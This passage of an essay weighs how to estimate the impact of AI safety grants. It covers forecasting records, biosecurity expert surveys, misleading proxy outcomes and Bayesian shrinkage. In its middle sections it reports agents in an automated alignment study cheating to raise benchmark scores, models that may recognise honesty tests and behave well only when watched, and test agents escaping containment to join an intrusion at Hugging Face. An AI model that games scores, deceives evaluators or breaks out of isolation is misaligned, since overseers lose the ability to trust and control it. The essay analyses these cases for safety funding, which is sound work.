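The later figures are also only estimates, since nobody can observe the deaths a vaccine prevented. When GiveWell first published its review of the vaccination programme, it estimated that its total funding of $120 million had prevented or would prevent about 27,000 deaths. It then found a mistake and raised the estimate to about 45,000. The first published estimate was off by a factor of 1.7, nearly as much as the forecast for the first grant. AI safety work would have no death rates or vaccination records to calculate from, so the figure used to score a forecast could easily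 be less reliable than the forecast.

### Forecasts ten years or more ahead

A vaccination grant takes two or three years to review, but the danger that safety work addresses may be decades away. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how forecasts made at least ten years ahead had turned out. He had noticed that believers in such forecasts cite a few that came true, while sceptics cite a few that failed badly. He hoped to replace these anecdotes with statistics, but concluded that it is difficult to learn much from old forecasts.

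Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them are missing. In 1980, one forecast was that 400 cities would pass a population of one million by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it had to guess, because their sources gave figures for other years but not for 2000.

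The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. It is usually unclear how hard the questions were, and a correct answer to an easy one, such as whether the world will have more than five billion people in ten years, shows no skill. To show skill, forecasters must beat a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, and the old studies seldom allow a fair comparison. Most of these studies gave forecasters little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check the answers. Researchers did not assign people at random to different methods, so it is hard to learn which methods work.

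Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts to get around some of these problems, but its results were also hard to learn from. His findings leave open how much accuracy people lose when they forecast ten years ahead, so a funder has no measured discount to apply to a forecast for 2036.

The best evidence Muehlhauser found was the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to run, mostly predicted events one to six months away. But in an earlier project, Tetlock had asked experts to forecast politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. Each question had a fixed set of possible answers, so he could compare the experts' forecasts with random guesses. One question was whether a country would spend a larger share of its budget on defence in ten years' time.

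When Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. His "long-term" results therefore came mainly from forecasts three to five years ahead. People often cite these results as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy did decline towards chance, but less than he had expected from the claim. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the longer forecasts in 2023.

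Even a good record on such questions would only partly reassure a funder. Borders and defence budgets usually change slowly, so an expert can often do well by predicting that the next decade will resemble this one. People fund AI safety work because they fear that the next decade will be different.

Funders can at least avoid the faults of the old forecasts. "Incident reporting will make AI much safer by 2036" would be as useless to a future researcher as the prediction about the weather. A better forecast would give a 60% chance that, at the end of 2036, US law will require the five largest AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. It would also need a definition of "serious", someone to check the outcome, and a second probability that the same law would exist without the grant. People could score this forecast, though it would still predict a milestone rather than an improvement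 in safety.

### Forecasting the effect of a safety grant

A funder can break the forecast for the reporting standard into parts and ask which of them these records cover:

impact = (chance of adoption with the grant − chance of adoption without it) × reduction in risk if adopted.

Suppose the team has a 60% chance of finishing the standard in time for a new law, and a 40% chance that the government adopts it if they do. With the grant, the chance of adoption is then 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. If no one else would have written such a standard, and adoption would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, the grant reduces the risk by 0.24 × 0.5, or 0.12 percentage points.

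The funder can get reasonable evidence about the 60% and the 40% by finding out how often similar teams finished on time and how often governments adopted similar standards, and by scoring its own forecasts as they come due. If this leads it to lower the 60% to 50%, the estimated impact falls only from 0.12 to 0.10 points.

The chance of adoption without the grant is harder to check, because nobody will see what would have happened. If the government had a 16% chance of adopting a similar standard anyway, the grant raises the chance by only 8 points and the impact falls to 0.04, a third of the original figure. GiveWell made this kind of error with vitamin A. A funder might learn something by looking at whether similar standards appeared in places without outside money, such as other countries or industries.

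The funder cannot use any scored forecast to check whether the last figure, the 0.5 points, is reasonable. If one adviser thinks adoption would reduce the risk by 0.05 points and another thinks 1 point, their estimates of the impact differ by a factor of 20 even when they agree on everything else. A better Brier score on milestones would not narrow that gap. It would also be a poor reason to trust one adviser over the other, because someone can be very good at predicting when a team will finish a document and have no idea what the document will achieve.

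The advisers could still make differing forecasts that someone can check soon. The more optimistic adviser presumably expects incident reports to reveal faults that companies would otherwise have missed, and expects the companies to fix them. Each adviser could predict how many such faults the reports will reveal in the first year and what share the companies will fix within six months. The optimist should lower the estimate of 1 point if the reports reveal almost nothing new, and the pessimist should raise the estimate of 0.05 points if they reveal many such faults, though by how much depends on whether those faults are relevant to a catastrophe.

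## Expert forecasts and early results from AI safety itself

To settle their dispute about the reporting standard, the funder's two advisers could ask specialists to estimate what a safeguard would achieve, or look at what AI safety work has achieved so far, instead of relying on analogies to other fields.

### An epidemic with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) presents such estimates for the risk that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might help someone make a biological weapon. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (people who had done very well in tournaments for predicting world events), how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. Both groups then said how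 their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

| Scenario | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the last scenario, AI companies keep their models private and make them hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that is at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. The subtraction is rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different experts. The forecast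 also covers all the safeguards together, so a funder who pays only for better DNA screening can't tell how much of the benefit to expect.

Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* rejects an earlier survey because its experts were few, had not finished their education and were already worried about existential risks. Most of the institute's experts have doctorates, but it recruited some from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, so they may be more worried than the average biologist.

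Medians also hide how much people disagree. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey in which the institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a slightly broader event, an outbreak that causes 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median for 2028 was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. If safeguards removed 68% of the risk, as they do in the table, they would lower it by 0.0034 percentage points at the bottom of that range and by 0.68 at the top, so one reasonable forecaster could value the same grant 200 times as highly as another.

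Specialists and superforecasters have also disagreed with each other. In a tournament that the institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050, and specialists gave 8%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organisers asked for these forecasts without written reasons because they feared that discussion would spread dangerous information. This was probably wise, but it makes it hard to tell which group had the better reasons.

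### Why nobody can score the safeguard forecast

By 2029 people will know whether such an epidemic happened in 2028. But the safeguards will either have been in place that year or not, so at least one of the forecasts of 1.25% and 0.4% will assume conditions that did not occur. If AI has not enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza by then, both forecasts will. Either way, nobody can observe the difference between the two figures, which is what the funder wants to know.

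Even if a forecast's condition came true, the forecast would be hard to check because such epidemics are rare. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1.25% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 240 years with the safeguards in place and no such epidemic.

One way to test these forecasts without waiting is to see whether people stand by them when a condition comes true. The 1.5% in the table was conditional on AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If forecasters accepted the 1.5%, their estimates for 2028 should have risen about fivefold. But Parry and colleagues ran their survey after that result, and the median was still 0.3%.

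The second survey asked different people, so this isn't quite a contradiction. But one plausible reason the 1.5% was too high is that someone who expects AI to pass a test in 2035, when asked to suppose it passes in 2026, may imagine a world where AI is far more capable in every way. The result looks less alarming when an ordinary model passes the test in the real world. The 0.4% for a world with safeguards could be wrong for a similar reason, since people may imagine governments that are unusually careful about everything.

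### How the institute's forecasters have done on AI

The institute can score forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability, and its experts have predicted dates that were too late. Most thought the abilities in the 2025 study would arrive between 2030 and 2040. But o3 matched the virologists within months of the survey, at least five years earlier than most had expected, and AI had probably also reached a second ability. Parry and colleagues likewise note that scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests) have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term.

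They made the opposite mistake about a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic tasks in molecular biology. It randomly assigned some of them to use the internet alone and others to use AI models as well. Before the results came out, the institute's 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three main tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
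|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them. The percentages correspond to about five successful novices in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. Still, forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and it had no clear effect.

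These experts expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written test, but they also expected it to help people with laboratory work more than it did. A funder therefore can't correct their forecasts by moving them all in the same direction. Laboratory work is closer to the danger than a written test is, though still a long way from an epidemic.

When 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a sensible response to a small trial, but the trial could not show whose outbreak forecasts were right. Before they learned the result, the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, and the middle half of their forecasts still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. The whole group's forecasts moved closer together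 after the trial, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and closer agreement does not show that the forecasts became more accurate.

### When a proxy can stand for the harm

Both the written test and the laboratory trial are proxies for an epidemic. A proxy outcome can stand for the final one if the work affects the harm through the proxy. It isn't enough that the two tend to occur together. The effect of a precaution has two parts:

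effect on the harm = (change in the proxy × effect of the proxy on the harm) + effect by other routes.

A proxy is a good guide to an intervention's impact if it influences the harm and the intervention has little effect on the harm by other routes. For example, the amount of CFCs in the air is a good proxy for damage to the ozone layer, because the Montreal Protocol protected the layer by reducing CFCs.

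The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a study of heart patients in the late 1980s, is a well-known case of a misleading proxy. People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so giving them drugs that suppress the extra beats seemed reasonable. But nobody knew whether this reduced the risk, as the trial's preliminary report noted in 1989. Earlier studies had been too small to settle the question, according to Wiki Journal Club.

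The researchers chose patients in whom one of the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, and randomly gave them either that drug or a placebo. They soon had to stop giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent cardiac arrest and deaths from an irregular heartbeat, but 5.7% of treated patients suffered one or the other, compared with 2.2% of those on a placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that researchers also ended a second trial early after a third drug, moricizine, caused too many deaths in the first two weeks.

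Doctors could hardly have discovered from their own patients that encainide and flecainide increased deaths. A doctor who treated 30 people with either drug would have seen steadier heartbeats in all 30 and perhaps one or two more deaths than usual, in a group where some deaths were expected anyway.

The trial is famous because the proxy failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail. But it does show that a proxy can improve in every patient while the treatment kills some of them. The medical researchers learned this by counting deaths in two groups. AI safety researchers can't do that with catastrophes, so they have to argue from what they know about how a precaution works.

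### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging early results. The study tested whether AI agents could do part of alignment research by themselves. It covered ten failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and exploiting loopholes in a task. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, invented training methods and tried them on a small AI model for about 30 minutes at a time.

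The agents tried to improve the small model's results on three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, they received a score for how much of the possible improvement they had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. For two benchmarks, this is the square root of their product, so an agent that closed 90% of the gap on one and nothing on the other would score zero. This kept agents from training a model for a single test. The rule was useful because improvements did not carry over to other benchmarks in a separate experiment where agents worked on only one.

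For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all of the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best one look better than it was by about 2.6 times the typical measurement error.

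Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these results are proxy outcomes. Benchmark results could improve because training made the model less inclined to deceive people, which would also make it less dangerous, or only because the model learned to recognise tests of honesty. The unseen benchmark and the simulated conversations make the second explanation less likely, but a capable model could learn to recognise those as well. In a further experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on being able to measure that awareness. A reliable test for models that behave well only when watched, like the one the funder is considering, would help here.

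In 39 of 1,601 attempts, Chen and colleagues caught an agent cheating to raise its score. In 26 of those, the agent ran the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which developers are confident that they have made a system safe when they have not. This could happen because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, and automated researchers could make systematic errors in them that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose tasks that benchmarks can check, so their success is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

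The study is more useful for judging what to fund. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. If the agents' results hold up, a grant for people to improve scores on existing benchmarks has little impact, because a company could soon get a similar improvement without it. The agents can't work on failures that have no benchmark, so a grant to build a good one may have more impact than before.

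### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a failure of containment in real use, so it is direct evidence about this one precaution rather than a proxy. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published reports on it in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents responsible isolated while they took a test of their hacking ability, but hundreds of them joined an attack on an outside company. METR concluded that their main aim was apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

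The break-in shows that such isolation can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often. One failure in a hundred similar tests would be a rate of 1%, while one in a hundred thousand would be 0.001%. The break-in also doesn't show that work on containment has no impact. There might have been many more break-ins without that work, just as there would be more road deaths without seat belts.

The agents' interest in the scoring resembles reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes, which was one of the ten failures Chen and colleagues studied. But the agents in that study reduced reward hacking in a model with about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Chen and colleagues also expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days. Their results therefore give little reason to think that the same training would have prevented the break-in.

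The incident is also relevant to the reporting standard. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so a standard that covered only AI developers would have missed the first report. OpenAI and an outside evaluator later explained publicly what had happened, as supporters of the standard hope companies will do. The funder would need to know whether other companies have fixed anything as a result, and it is too early to tell.

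### The dispute over training from human feedback

Older AI safety research has had more time to show results, but people still disagree about whether it helped. One dispute is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would make AI safer. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which started a commercial race.

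Christiano defends this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which he wrote soon after ChatGPT came out. He argues that researchers can hardly work on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, and the early experiments showed that it worked.

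Later results give this side some support. When the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues tried to make models less power-seeking, 95% of their methods trained a model to prefer some answers over others, a technique closely related to RLHF. But critics worry that such training only hides problems, because people reward answers that look good, including some that are bad. If so, human approval is a misleading proxy, as the steadier heartbeats were. Christiano replies that researchers can study this problem by training a model with a weak judge and having a stronger one check the results.

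The best evidence that RLHF sped up AI is the success of ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. One critic, replying to Christiano in the comments, guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano accepted that the figure might be right, but replied that it was only 2–5% of the $200–500 billion the critic estimated as the total. He thought this would bring human-level AI forward by no more than a week or two. The critic thought the extra money was probably three to five times as harmful as other investment in AI, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI.

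Christiano also thinks that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, led the team that Christiano believes built ChatGPT, and Christiano thinks Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and that Anthropic, some of whose staff had come from OpenAI, was almost the only other company to have set up such training in the meantime.

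Both sides looked for a natural experiment. OpenAI had released one model trained on examples of good answers and then a similar one trained with RLHF, and Christiano thought the second was only modestly better. Other commenters noted that OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic thought it behaved too badly to succeed commercially. If the guess is right, the case supports both sides, because RLHF would have made the chatbot less threatening and easier to sell.

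Another commenter argued that if others would have done the same work anyway, its effect must have been neutral. Christiano rightly objected that doing something sooner still matters. One can compare the two effects in terms of time:

extra time to prepare = how much sooner safety research starts − how much sooner dangerous AI arrives.

Suppose that RLHF would otherwise have come a year later, and that having it early brought dangerous AI four weeks closer. Safety researchers would have about 11 extra months to build on it. Even if it brought dangerous AI 20 weeks closer, they would have more than seven. If someone else would have developed RLHF within a month, both the extra time and the acceleration would be much smaller.

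On these invented figures, even a sceptic about the speed-up should be glad of the early start, as long as researchers could use the time well. Christiano's pick for the strongest argument against his impact casts doubt on whether they could: most of the research that followed RLHF did not work very well on GPT-3, the main language model of the time. If researchers had to wait for better models to make progress, the extra months were worth little, and the weeks that RLHF took off the time until dangerous AI would still count against it.

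## How confident to be

The funder's two advisers disagree by a factor of 20 about how much a reporting standard would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and early results will narrow that gap only slowly. Meanwhile, the funder needs an estimate that reflects how weak the evidence is. Statisticians and philosophers have several methods for including doubt in a calculation, but the funder still has to decide how large the doubt is.

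### Counting past efforts at a discount

In an invented example, the funder finds that five of eight earlier efforts to introduce incident reporting in other industries clearly helped. How likely is the AI standard to help too?

The funder starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before seeing any cases. Successes then make higher rates more plausible and failures lower ones, which gives a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate is. Its two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one, so five successes and three failures give Beta(6, 4). The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, or 6/10 = 0.60, which is also the probability that the next effort will help. The standard deviation, which measures how far the true rate is likely to be from the mean, is 0.15.

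This calculation treats an airline or a hospital as if it were an AI company. To correct for that, the funder can multiply each case by a similarity weight before adding it. With a weight of 0.2, the five successes count as one success and the three failures as 0.6 of a failure:

Beta(1 + 0.2 × 5, 1 + 0.2 × 3) = Beta(2, 1.6).

The mean is now 2/3.6, or 0.56, and the standard deviation is 0.23.

Medical statisticians call this a power prior and use it to borrow results from earlier trials. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000, according to *From priors to performance* (2026). *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* applies the same formula to trials that recruit too few children. Multiplying the weight by the number of earlier patients gives roughly the number of patients borrowed, so the funder's eight cases are worth about 1.6 cases from AI itself.

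| Weight of each case | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that most such efforts fail | Mean after one failure in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(6, 4) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | Beta(2, 1.6) | 0.56 | 0.23 | 41% | 0.43 |
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% | 0.33 |

The mean hardly moves because the weight shrinks successes and failures in the same proportion. Five out of eight is 0.625 at any weight, and the uniform prior has a mean of 0.50, so the result always lies between the two. The spread grows because eight cases weighted at a fifth count as only 1.6, which gives a much less precise estimate of the true rate. A funder who looks only at the mean would miss this. After one failed reporting scheme in AI, the estimate falls by 5 points if the old cases count fully and by 12 if they count for a fifth.

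The mean is stable only if all the cases get the same weight. If the funder gives the five successes a weight of 0.3 and the three failures 0.1, the mean rises to 0.66. If the weights are swapped, it falls to 0.44. An advocate could therefore change the answer considerably by arguing that the failures were not comparable. Equal weights also cannot correct a record in which historians preferred to write about successes.

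According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of power priors in medicine is that the weight is hard to choose. Medical researchers can at least compare the earlier patients with the new ones and borrow less if the two groups differ, but the funder has no AI results to compare.

### Cases that share a cause or a historian

The calculation also assumes that the eight efforts are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose one historian judged all eight, and credited a reporting scheme whenever accidents fell after it began. If accidents were falling for other reasons, the same mistake could account for several of the five successes. Or suppose most of the schemes copied the one in aviation and succeeded because they had the same kind of regulator. The eight cases would then be little better than one as evidence about a field with a different kind of regulator.

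A common approximation for this is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of cases and r, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly any two of them tend to come out alike for a shared reason. Eight independent cases count as eight, and eight that always agree count as one. With r at 0.3, they count as 8/3.1, or 2.6.

The funder can apply both this discount and the similarity weight, because the discount reflects how informative the eight cases are about each other's industries, while the weight reflects how much those industries resemble AI. Applying both leaves 2.6 × 0.2, or about half a case. The mean is then 0.53 and the standard deviation 0.27, almost the same as with no cases.

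### Doubt about the argument itself

A weight of 0.2 treats every past effort as slightly relevant. But perhaps the comparison is either good or worthless, depending on whether small AI failures share their causes with large ones. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this kind of doubt by splitting the probability in two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

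X is the event in question and A is the claim that the argument about it is sound. Suppose the funder is 60% confident in the comparison with other industries, and would give the standard a 0.30 chance of helping if the comparison were unsound. The 0.60 from the full count then becomes

0.60 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Ord and colleagues developed the formula for very small probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that the report contains a serious mistake is probably much larger. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is about one in a million, a thousand times what the report claimed. One analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion a year. Even a one in 10,000 chance of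 a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument is wrong. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years, though their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

Ord and colleagues think this correction matters little for moderate probabilities, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That is true for a careful physics calculation, which is unlikely to be flawed. An argument from aviation to AI is much more likely to be wrong, so the correction lowers the funder's estimate by 12 percentage points.

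The funder can build the 60% from separate estimates. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into its theory, its model and its calculations. Here the theory is that reporting prevents disasters by revealing causes they share with small failures. The model is that these eight efforts are a fair guide to the AI standard, and the calculation is the count of successes. If the funder gives these a 70%, 90% and 95% chance of being right, each assuming the previous ones are right, the product is about 60%. The theory is the least certain of the three, so it is the most useful to investigate.

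The 0.30 is harder to defend. Ord and colleagues say the same of the corresponding figure in the collider case, because it has to be estimated on the assumption that the best argument has failed. If the funder used 0.10 instead, the estimate would be 0.40, and with 0.50 it would be 0.56.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose the funder finds one that also supports 0.60, with the same 40% chance of being unsound. If the two arguments' flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is only 16%, and the estimate rises back to 0.55. A comparison with railways would not raise the estimate this much, because it would probably fail for the same reason as the comparison with aviation.

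### Charging once for each doubt

Using both methods would count the same doubt twice. A cautious funder might give each case a weight of 0.2 and then allow for a 40% chance that the comparison is unsound, which gives 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.4, or about 0.46. But the weight is already low because other industries may be a poor guide to AI, and the 40% reflects the same worry.

The two methods also use different fallback figures. The estimate approaches the uniform prior's 0.50 as the weight approaches zero, but it is 0.30 in the other method if the comparison is unsound. If the funder used 0.50 in both, each method alone would give 0.56, so most of the gap between 0.56 and 0.48 comes from different assumptions about safety projects in general rather than from greater doubt about aviation.

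*From priors to performance* likewise presents the two mechanisms as separate options. A power prior can give the old evidence a fixed weight, which new data don't change. In a mixture, which resembles the method of Ord and colleagues, new data change the confidence in the old evidence. The funder's confidence in the comparison would fall from 60% to 46% if a first AI reporting scheme failed, and rise to 75% if the scheme succeeded. The mixture is better for a funder whose main doubt is whether small and large AI failures have the same causes, because that is either broadly true or broadly false. A weight makes more sense if each industry resembles AI in some ways and not in others.

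Using both a weight and a split is reasonable when they cover different doubts. The weight could reflect how much airlines differ from AI companies, and the split could reflect the chance that someone miscounted the successes. The funder would then need to put the chance that the argument is sound well above 60%, because the 60% included the doubt about similarity.

### Shrinking a large estimate

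Analogies can produce very large estimates of how much a project helps. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that donors should combine such estimates with what they already know about similar actions, and trust rough estimates less than precise ones.

His simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by readers' reviews. It gives each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review scores 3.78, while a beer with a hundred scores 4.88. The uniform prior similarly adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

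For estimates without a number of reviews, Karnofsky uses bell curves. The prior is one curve and the new estimate is another, and the combined mean is an average in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation. Suppose an average grant has a value of 1. The funder's prior for a new grant has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An argument from aviation suggests that the reporting standard is worth 10, with a standard error of 3. The prior then has a weight of 1/1² and the estimate a weight of 1/3², so

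(1 × 1 + 10 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 1.9.

The estimate counts one ninth as much as the prior, so a project that seemed ten times as good as average is probably less than twice as good. If the standard error were 1 instead of 3, the best guess would be 5.5 times as good as average.

Shrinkage can change which project ranks first. If the AI test has an estimated value of only 4 but a standard error of 1, its adjusted value is 2.5 and it ranks above the standard. The order stays the same when all the estimates are equally uncertain and have the same prior.

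Karnofsky objects to multiplying an estimate by a rough probability that it is right, such as 10%, because the discount doesn't depend on how extreme the claim is. He gives *Probing the Improbable* as an example of this approach. Under his own method, a larger claim can have a lower adjusted value. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X has a standard error of X, its adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). The adjusted value is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100.

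In the comments, Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but said the right prior is not always a bell curve. His objection is reasonable. Under the funder's prior, a grant worth 10 is nine standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of a grant that good is less than one in a billion billion. Anyone who thinks one grant in a hundred is ten times as good as average should reject that prior and shrink the estimate less. Karnofsky's warning still applies to an argument so rough that it would be nearly as likely to produce a value of 10 for an ordinary project as for one that is really worth 10.

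### Choosing the project that looks best

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of several is usually too high, so people tend to choose projects whose value they have overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that much. When the true values are one unit apart, people who pick the highest estimate choose the best option 73% of the time, but they still overestimate the value of their choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader pointed out a mistake in their simulation. Ord and colleagues worry about this kind of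 calculation error.

The project with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, and analogies make this worse because they give rough estimates. Suppose a funder has ten proposals, each with a true value of 1, and estimates each with a standard error of 3. The highest estimate will be 5.6 on average. If only five of the estimates are that rough and the other five have a standard error of 1, the highest rough estimate will be about 3.5 too high on average and the highest precise one about 1.2 too high. The funder will therefore usually choose a project with a rough estimate.

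Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every estimate before choosing, which corrects the bias if the prior is right. Statisticians are still improving such methods. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), for example, corrects estimates from experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. The standard error in an experiment comes from the data, but the funder has to guess the standard error of an analogy.

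The prior is just as hard to obtain, because it depends on a reference class, and people can disagree about which class to use. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and adds that nobody has these figures. The spread of the prior matters as much as its mean. If the funder's prior had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the reporting standard would be worth 5.5 instead of 1.9. David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's post, made a similar calculation from an estimate of $100 per life saved, which he assumed was typical of the best 5% of charities. The average charity would then save a life for about $260 if nearly all charities were within a factor of 10 of one another, and for about $4,500 if they spanned a factor of 10,000.

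Karnofsky concludes that an honest intuition is often better than a rough formula, because people know more than they can write down. But as Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out, intuition is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because someone who compares projects informally is still uncertain, may still be biased and still picks the one that seems best. With a formula, a colleague can at least see that the funder assumed a standard deviation of 1 and ask how the result would change if it were 3.

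### When the work might do harm

These calculations measure how much good a project does, and the main risk they account for is that it does none. But safety work can also do harm. Incident reports might help companies find and fix faults, but they might also reassure a regulator enough to allow riskier systems, or show rivals which methods are worth copying. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) examines what people should do when they can't tell whether the overall effect is good or bad.

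Some ignorance of this kind is harmless. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive and therefore much of later history. These effects probably outweigh the help itself, and they do not actually cancel out. But for every story in which helping her leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves argues that the two deserve equal probability, so they cancel out in expected value.

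She calls a case complex when there are specific reasons to expect good indirect effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, nets that protect children from malaria may affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal probability. The reporting standard is a similar case.

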